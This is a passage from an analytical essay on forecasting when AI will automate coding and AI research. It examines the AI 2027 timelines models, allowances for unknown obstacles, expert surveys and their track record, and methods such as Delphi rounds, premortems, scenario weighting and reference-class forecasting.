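The reply is a good defence of building models, but it does not support the entry for other gaps, which is still an intuition even though it is part of a model. The corrections moved the date by 27 months, far more than the allowance for unlisted gaps did, which suggests that forecasters should worry about their own formulas at least as much as about missing abilities.

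Schwarz accepted the method but thought most of the gaps were too small. FutureSearch's estimates exceeded the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's by about eight months for engineering complexity, 14 for feedback loops, seven for cost and speed, and ten for other gaps. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce examples of it or check an AI's attempts, so developing an AI that can do it is unlikely to go much faster. Lifland had argued in the forecast that an AI capable of long, well-specified projects would already have most of the skills for vaguer ones, since long projects contain many vague steps.

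The evidence since then is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but judged their own ideas badly without a clear score to work towards, which supports FutureSearch's view. But AI became able to do day-long software tasks without developers spending years on examples.

Another critic argued that this way of forecasting has a poor record because people are bad at saying which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Lifland replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but he agreed that forecasters should remember chess, which some people had expected to require general intelligence. The critic also noted that the list leaves out the ability to come up with new ideas, which Lifland said a superhuman coder hardly needs.

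Lifland is right about new ideas, because the definition of a superhuman coder excludes thinking of experiments. His answer on new gaps is weaker because, although RE-Bench is much closer to AI research than chess is to general intelligence, the people who judged the remaining distance also wrote the list of gaps. If closing one gap often reveals another, the time added for unlisted gaps should also grow with the number of listed ones, and a single entry at the end of the list is probably too small.

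### Replacing the list with a trend

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the level at which AI could replace a company's coders, without using a list of gaps. It also simulates growth in computing power and staff, and how much AI helps with research. Its headline milestone is the less demanding automated coder.

Comparing the two generations of models gives a rare estimate of how much an omission can shift a forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming superexponential growth, while the new one put it in December 2031. Of this five-year difference, the group attributes about two years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow. The remaining year comes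 from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model left out because it treated labour as the only input to software progress.

Forethought's interviewees named computing power for experiments as the main bottleneck in 2025, so the field knew about it, but it was missing from this model. Its effect of about a year is well above the 5.5-month median of Lifland's entry for other gaps and close to the 13-month mean. This is weak evidence, because it is one case and the figure comes from another model, but it suggests that the mean is a better guide than the median to how much time an omitted obstacle adds.

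In the new model, doubts about unlisted obstacles again go into the required time horizon. Lifland's median for that horizon was 125 years, according to the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, while Kokotajlo's was three years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the group's estimate at the time of 5.5 months per doubling.

A few months later, Kokotajlo reduced his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At his new estimate of four months per doubling, this took about six months off the forecast. The change was a reasonable response to a good model, but it shows that an allowance for unknown obstacles differs little from a general impression of how well AI is doing.

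The shape of the curve matters even more. One of the 33 parameters in the group's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). This parameter sets whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to be, because the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, apply at every length. They therefore expect that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

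An unlisted obstacle could break this pattern. One reader of the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* asked how the group knew that tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours would not require abilities that shorter tasks never use. A forecaster who thinks longer tasks are likely to require such abilities should not assume that later doublings get easier. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, when the doublings were made steady and his other settings were left unchanged.

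### Measuring the speed-up of coding

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave the most weight to uplift. The AI Futures Project's simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, the doubling time is d, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then

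time remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

A good measurement of uplift reflects every obstacle that limits agents' usefulness today, even those missing from a list of gaps. For example, if agents lose track of instructions or write code that engineers have to repair, the engineers save less time. But the measurement can't account for obstacles that will matter only later. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives the example of AI's honesty and willingness to do what its users want. The uplift trend includes the effect of any past problems with these traits, but if they improve more slowly than technical skill, they could become the bottleneck and slow the trend.

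Uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found values of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey found an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other estimates are kept the same, a current uplift of 1.2 would put the automated coder 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 would put it 13 months away.

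A reader commented below the August update that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. Amdahl's law supports this objection. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the other 5%, uplift would be 20, which is Kokotajlo's target. But the company would still need its engineers to do that 5%.

The full model can account for unlisted obstacles by assuming that coding tasks vary in difficulty and that a few may remain out of AI's reach long after it has learned the rest. However, the model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of them, since the group considers a permanent exception unrealistic. An unlisted obstacle can therefore delay the automated coder in this model but not prevent it.

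### The adjustments that remain

Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave very similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is some reassurance against errors in any one measure, but it is weak evidence against obstacles that have not yet slowed progress, because all three methods extend past trends and would miss the same obstacle. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

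As another check, Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened since. By August 2026, progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The lag reflects every obstacle that has slowed AI since April 2025, listed or not, so it is a useful correction to the original list. But it is still an extrapolation, and like uplift, it leaves out obstacles that have not yet slowed progress.

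The three forecasters then made very different allowances for what the model leaves out. In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

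Only part of the disagreement is about unknowns, because each forecaster also chose different settings for the model. But Kokotajlo set his median just one month earlier than the model's result. He said he knew of no other argument strong enough to change it much. That is a weak reason for leaving out unlisted obstacles, since nobody can have an argument about an obstacle they haven't thought of. He gave a better reason in December 2025, when he said that AI had been overcoming one supposed limitation after another for a decade.

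Lifland again moved his forecast later for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and for a possible shortage of data. Halstead thought the model's probabilities were too confident, and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Some of his reasons pointed to earlier dates, but he listed "other unknown unknowns" as a reason for a later median. The change has little effect on the near-term forecast and roughly doubles the chance that the automated coder arrives after January 2035.

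These adjustments are easier to interpret than those from April 2025. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, so the adjustments no longer combine government intervention with technical obstacles.

Halstead also made a separate allowance for steps that have to happen one after another and that the model leaves out. Until the August update, for example, the model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after researchers find a better algorithm. After the automated coder arrives, the model sometimes has AI overtaking top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a few months. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead required this to take at least six months.

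## How well can experts judge what a list leaves out?

The allowances for unlisted gaps in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast ranged from 3 to 14.7 months, and nobody can check them yet. But psychologists have tested how well people estimate the missing part of a list when the experimenter knows what is missing.

### A car that will not start

The best-known test is in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The test's tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

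One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed, so the causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems".

| Tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| First pruned tree | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Second pruned tree | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

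People who saw the first pruned tree moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems", and those who saw the second moved just over a quarter. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics made much the same mistake. Asking people to consider how complete the tree was only partly helped.

The expected shares come from the group that saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people may redefine the remaining branches to include the missing causes. For example, someone who sees no ignition branch could count a broken ignition switch as part of the starting system.

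Tripling the allowance for unlisted obstacles would not reliably correct this bias. The expected shares were about three times the actual ones, but that factor depends on how much the experimenters removed. Forecasters don't know how much is missing from their own lists, and if a list is nearly complete, tripling the allowance will make it less accurate.

The participants also had an easier task than AI forecasters, because they all knew that cars have batteries and only had to remember it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forecasters will neglect known obstacles, such as electricity supply, when a list omits them. It is weaker evidence about obstacles that nobody has thought of, though there is little reason to expect people to judge those better.

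### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), explained results like these by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. When someone compares a possibility A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

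P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out a possibility, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support because the details remind people of evidence they had overlooked. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether some obstacle will delay automated research beyond 2030. If "some obstacle" has a support of 4 and "no such delay" has 6, the judged chance of a delay is 4/10, or 40%. If the question instead mentions "a shortage of electricity, a shortage of chips, poor research judgement or some other obstacle", and this raises the support to 9, the judged chance becomes 9/15, or 60%, although only the wording has changed.

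Unpacking a category into its parts can make estimates more or less accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. But for unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32% for the whole category to 53% for the sum of its parts, which was further from the true figure of below 10%.

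A longer list of obstacles tends to make a delay seem more likely, even if the added obstacles are trivial. Splitting a forecast into steps that must all succeed has a similar effect. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, but dividing the same work into three steps with an 80% chance each gives 51%. Forecasters should give smaller steps higher probabilities, but may not raise them enough.

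Support theory does not explain every inconsistency. Under its formula, the judged probabilities of a possibility and its only alternative always add to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Interviewers could check for this by asking some experts for the chance that an unlisted obstacle causes a long delay, and others for the chance that none does.

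### Tasks and occupations

Surveys of AI researchers have produced a much larger inconsistency. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116.

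Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's date for occupations is 69 years later than its date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that full automation of labour also requires companies to deploy the technology. That would be a good reason for a delay, but the survey asked what machines *could* be built to do, so deployment shouldn't affect the answers.

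In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander found the same problem in the series' first survey, in 2016, where the two dates were 2061 and 2138. He points out that the question about all occupations came after questions about particular ones. One possible explanation, suggested by support theory, is that thinking about particular jobs reminds researchers of obstacles that the words "every task" do not bring to mind. The survey did not test this explanation, and the two questions differ in other ways.

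Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that researchers probably think more clearly about tasks than occupations, so readers should mostly rely on the task question's date of 2047 and use the occupation question's date of 2116 only for comparisons with similarly worded surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely individual researchers differ. This approach is better for someone worried about overlooked obstacles, because the occupation question may have brought some real ones to mind. However, the combined date is still an average of two answers that cannot both be right.

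Wording does not always matter this much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experience. Some questions gave a year and asked for a probability, while others gave a probability and asked for a year. The median forecasts from the two formats did not differ significantly.

### Newer surveys

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. They had already moved a long way from the 2022 survey, which put the task milestone in 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did, and the occupation milestone in 2164. The newest published round surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the outcome as "sooner than we thought".

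A more recent panel, which included AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting competitions), answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth of their occupation on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

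The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' median is later if we include the futures in which AGI does not arrive this century. Their overall chance reaches 50% when their chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, which the experts dated to 2050 and 2065, their overall median is roughly 2057.

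Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2033 in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from a survey of people who had volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025. Each group used a different definition of human-level AI, but differences in who took part probably also affect the medians.

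In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults the same questions. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff see more of what AI can do, but a panel of only such people could easily overlook obstacles in the outside world.

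### The record of the milestone forecasts

The surveys also asked about specific achievements, which are easier to grade than human-level AI. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander graded them in 2023, six had come later than the median forecast, six had come earlier, and the essay had come exactly on time.

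Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted the same milestones much less accurately. By 2023, nine had arrived before the new median forecasts and none had arrived late. This overstates the bias a little, because every median was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. But eight of the nine had arrived before the date by which researchers gave them even a 10% chance. Some had happened before the survey. For instance, an AI beat leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027.

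ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. The researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predictions and the actual order. Alexander suggests that people translate how hard something sounds into a conventional number of years. In support of this, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between 2016 and 2022.

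The largest known error concerns mathematics. In 2016 the researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026. The researchers had presumably overestimated some difficulties or failed to foresee the methods that would overcome them. Either way, their dates were too late, which is the opposite of the error that overlooking an obstacle would cause.

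One-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In spring 2026, experts predicted that AI's time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

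Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So excellent general forecasters may still do badly on AI, and adding more time for unknown obstacles would have made most of these forecasts worse. But the evidence is mainly about AI's abilities, and it doesn't test whether the same people would overlook obstacles that appear only when whole research projects are automated.

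### Six years of progress in two

In a small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly how much automated research would speed up AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites the study for the chance that six years of progress could happen in two.

Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters took part. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and one had a doctorate in computer science. They gave the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024.

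Effective compute measures the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. Because algorithms can also add abilities that are hard to compare, in the question a hypothetical panel of experts judged when two models were equally useful.

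| Group | Median chance | If AI beats researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

Superforecasters' estimates rose to 18% under the condition about month-long projects, while the experts' median hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues describe the rise as if it applied to forecasters in general. The condition removed most of the disagreement between the groups, which suggests they had disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level in time.

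The superforecasters' answers also imply a limit on how likely they thought this was. If AI that beats researchers on such projects leads to rapid acceleration 18% of the time, and the total chance of acceleration is 8%, the chance of getting such AI can be at most 8/18, or 44%. (This is approximate, because medians of several people's answers need not be consistent in the way one person's should be.)

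Even with the condition met, both groups gave about an 80% chance that progress would not triple in time. This roughly measures everything that could still prevent the tripling, such as a shortage of computing power, slow experiments, unnamed obstacles or too little time before 2029. The study doesn't separate these causes. Most participants did not expect the growth of physical computing power to speed up much.

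The choice of condition mattered a lot. When participants were asked to assume that AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, their forecasts changed little, partly because many already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant cited Owen's interviews to argue that the benchmark missed novelty and open-ended planning. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

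With 18 participants, the exact medians mean little, and METR warns that some may have understood the questions differently. The forecast also remains unresolved. Lifland and colleagues report that METR has since estimated progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is close enough to a tripling to make an 8% chance look low, although the pilot's definition requires the faster pace to hold over two full years.

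### Writing lists alone

People think mostly about the obstacles they are shown, so an organiser can begin by showing them none. Everyone gets the same precisely defined milestone, such as an AI that could replace a company's researchers, and writes down every obstacle they can think of. The organiser merges duplicates and starts a discussion only after collecting the lists.

Experiments on brainstorming support this order. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that people working alone produced more ideas in total than the same number working as a group, mainly because group members had to wait their turn to speak. Having more ideas is useful when the aim is to find omissions, though the ideas are not necessarily better.

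A list written from memory also shows what people think of first, which can differ from what they consider likely or important. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that researchers are generally not concerned about human extinction. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly about very bad outcomes, including extinction, even among those who expected AI to be good overall, 48% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance.

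These results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. An expert could similarly leave a power shortage off a list of obstacles but give it a substantial probability when asked about it. So after collecting the individual lists, the organiser should hold a second round in which everyone estimates the probability of the obstacles others named.

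### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method formalizes that second round. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their answers. This usually happens two or more times. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and specialists can learn about obstacles outside their field from the other experts' reasons.

In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, unlike questions about AI systems that don't exist yet.

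*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to AI with 272 experts and asked them to choose their three main concerns from 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts chose. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was some agreement, but not much. The result is useful because it preserves the disagreement, which pressing the experts for a joint answer would have hidden.

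That part of the study also started from a fixed list of risks. Repeated rounds on a fixed list can improve the estimates for its entries, but they won't add an entry unless the facilitator asks for one. If only one specialist has noticed an obstacle and the summary reports just the group's median, that specialist may also move towards the majority before anyone else has considered the argument. The facilitator should therefore circulate unusual reasons in full, even when they come from one person.

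### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that their forecast has already failed and explain why. A group that expects automated AI research by 2030 might suppose that it is now 2035 and companies still depend on human researchers. Each person writes an explanation alone, the group collects them, and everyone reconsiders the forecast. Saying that the failure has happened gives people permission to criticise a plan they may have supported.

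Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested the underlying idea in 1989. People gave more reasons for an outcome when told it was certain than when told it was only possible. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers counted the reasons but could not check whether they were correct. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem reduced students' confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did.

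Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before. A premortem about delay also asks people for reasons on only one side of the forecast, so support theory predicts that delay will seem more likely afterwards whether or not those reasons are good. The simplest remedy is to run a second exercise in which people imagine that automated research has arrived two years early. Researchers who had done this for mathematics in 2022 might have thought of ways for AI to prove publishable theorems well before 2037.

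### Conditional questions

A conditional question can directly measure how much probability an expert leaves for unlisted obstacles. The interviewer first asks for the chance of automated AI research by 2032. The expert then names the main obstacles, and the interviewer asks for the same chance assuming all of them are gone by 2030. If the answer is 70%, the other 30% covers both obstacles the expert did not name and the possibility that two years is too short. Repeating the second question with a deadline of 2040 helps to separate the two. If the answer rises to 95%, most of the 30% came from the short deadline.

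The pilot study shows that such questions can locate a disagreement, as the month-long projects did for experts and superforecasters. There is less evidence that these questions make forecasts more accurate. Many conditions never come true, so nobody can score the answers that depend on them. A condition also implies more than it states. If AI has overcome every named obstacle by 2030, it has probably been improving quickly, which makes further obstacles seem easier too. The 30% may therefore be too low for a future in which AI improves slowly.

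A conditional question is the only one of the four procedures that produces a number for obstacles nobody can name. But the expert still has to make up that number, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that it will often be too small. Individual lists, Delphi rounds and premortems can reduce the problem by moving obstacles that someone already knows about out of the residual category and estimating them separately. None of the four procedures can reveal an obstacle that no participant can imagine, or how long it would take to clear.

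## How do scenario weights and past forecasting errors shift the dates?

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious unlisted obstacle still has to turn that figure into a date. Scenario weighting is one way to do this. The forecaster describes several possible futures, estimates the dates in each as if it were certain to happen, and averages the estimates according to how probable each future is. With two futures, the chance of reaching a milestone by time t is

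P(by t) = w × P(by t | obstacle) + (1 − w) × P(by t | no obstacle)

where the weight w is the probability that the obstacle exists. Lifland's entry for other gaps in the AI 2027 forecast added at least a little delay to every simulated future. Scenario weighting adds a long delay to some futures and none to the others.

### An invented example

A forecaster thinks AI that can replace a company's researchers has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2030 if there is no further serious obstacle. With such an obstacle, the chances for the same dates are 10%, 25% and 55%. If the obstacle has a 30% probability, the overall chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. The table gives the other results. Its medians assume that the chance rises steadily between the dates.

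| Weight on the obstacle | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Median | Not by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% | December 2027 | 5% |
| 30% | 38% | 63.5% | 83% | June 2028 | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 52.5% | 75% | November 2028 | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 25% | 55% | August 2030 | 45% |

The medians alone understate how much the obstacle matters. Giving it a 30% weight delays the median by less than six months but more than triples the chance that the AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. A 50% weight delays the median by about 11 months and makes that outcome five times as likely.

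Averaging the medians overstates the delay. The obstacle delays the median by 32 months if it exists, and 30% of that is almost ten months, well above the correct figure. The correct figure is lower because most early arrivals come from the futures without an obstacle, which still account for most of the probability.

The severity of the obstacle has even less effect on the median. If the chances with the obstacle were 0%, 5% and 20%, a 30% weight would put the median in late August 2028, about two months later than before. The chance of no arrival by the end of 2030 would rise from 17% to 27.5%. So the weight is mainly what matters for estimating the median, but severity also matters when planning for a late arrival.

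The forecaster also has to define "serious", for example as causing a delay of at least a year. Otherwise, two people could agree on a weight of 30% while one means a month's delay and the other a decade's.

### Scenarios without weights

Two of the main reports of 2026 present scenarios but assign them no weights. Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of AI research could go. In the "explosion", AI multiplies researchers' productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000, and progress becomes so fast that it soon overcomes any bottleneck. In the "fizzle", AI also takes over a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to drive further improvement, and AI's abilities level off early. The other two are the Amdahl's law and "expanding pie" models.

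These four models can't be weighted as they stand, because weights have to add up to 100% and several of the models could be partly true at once. A forecaster could instead weight two futures, one in which AI ends up doing all of the research and one in which people still do some of it. AI does all of it in the explosion model and might in the fizzle model, but people still do some in the other two.

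*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, instead sorts experts into three groups and gives the dates their views imply. "Scaling maximalists" think current methods with more computing power will be enough, which implies AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AI needs new ideas, which implies the mid-2030s to 2040s if fairly modest innovations are enough, and the 2050s or later if deep learning has fundamental limits. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

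The economic skeptics predict a different event, so their dates don't belong in the same average. The other date ranges barely overlap, so the median is very sensitive to the weights. It would be in the early 2030s with a 55% weight on the scaling view, but in the mid-2030s with 45%.

The review recommends using the scenarios to test plans and doesn't endorse any forecast. It points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. This approach is sensible for cheap precautions that are useful in every scenario. But someone choosing between a three-year and a fifteen-year research programme has to weight the scenarios, even if they never write the weights down.

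Some forecasters' adjustments imply a scenario weight. Halstead lowered his chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, which is equivalent to giving a one-in-seven weight to futures in which it cannot arrive by then. If it sometimes could arrive in those futures, the weight would have to be higher. Expressing his adjustment as a weight makes it easier to compare with other people's, but doesn't show whether one in seven is a good estimate. To judge that, forecasters can look at how earlier plans and predictions turned out.

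### Overruns in large projects

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from about one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years.

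Kahneman later blamed divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Nobody could have predicted these particular events, but Fox's figures already reflected events like them. The outside view appeals to people worried about unknown bottlenecks mainly because the durations of past projects include delays from obstacles that their planners had not listed.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy in 1979. People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 with students finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.

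The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the remedy, reference class forecasting, into a practical method. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, looks up how far each one overran, and uses those overruns to adjust the new estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk the planner will accept. In 2004, guidance for the British Department for Transport recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

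Overruns vary a lot between types of project. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2002 study of 258 transport projects, costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for railways and 20% for roads. In a later study, 245 large dams took an average of 44% longer than planned. Applying the figure for dams to a milestone expected in two years would add about ten and a half months.

Computing projects are a closer match. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 of these projects went over budget by 27% on average, but one in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. Scenario weighting suits this pattern better than a fixed allowance, because most projects had modest overruns and a minority had very large ones. A forecaster who accepted the comparison could start with a weight of about 17% on a serious obstacle.

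### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 by year-end. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

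METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The horizon was therefore doubling every two months, while Cotra's median forecast required a doubling only every five months. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, she called it much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

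No measured horizon had passed 24 hours by then, but progress had been faster than she forecast. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks left that could challenge the model. Still, of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra had good data, knew the trend and had already allowed for some acceleration, but her estimate was too low.

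Longer-range forecasts have moved earlier too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's 2020 model had a median of around 2050, and newer data moved it to around 2030. If forecasts were unbiased, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier dates were too late. This isn't proof, because AGI has not arrived and the revised dates could all turn out to be too early. In late 2025, some forecasters also moved their dates later.

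### Which record fits?

The AI record is closer in subject, but it mostly covers abilities that a test can score, while the construction record covers whole projects, in which every part has to work. Self-driving cars are an example of AI in which every part had to work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, recall that several major car companies expected to have self-driving cars by 2021. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer had correctly predicted that the companies would not, because of the "long tail of unusual situations" on the road. Cars that handled ordinary traffic well were still years from being a product.

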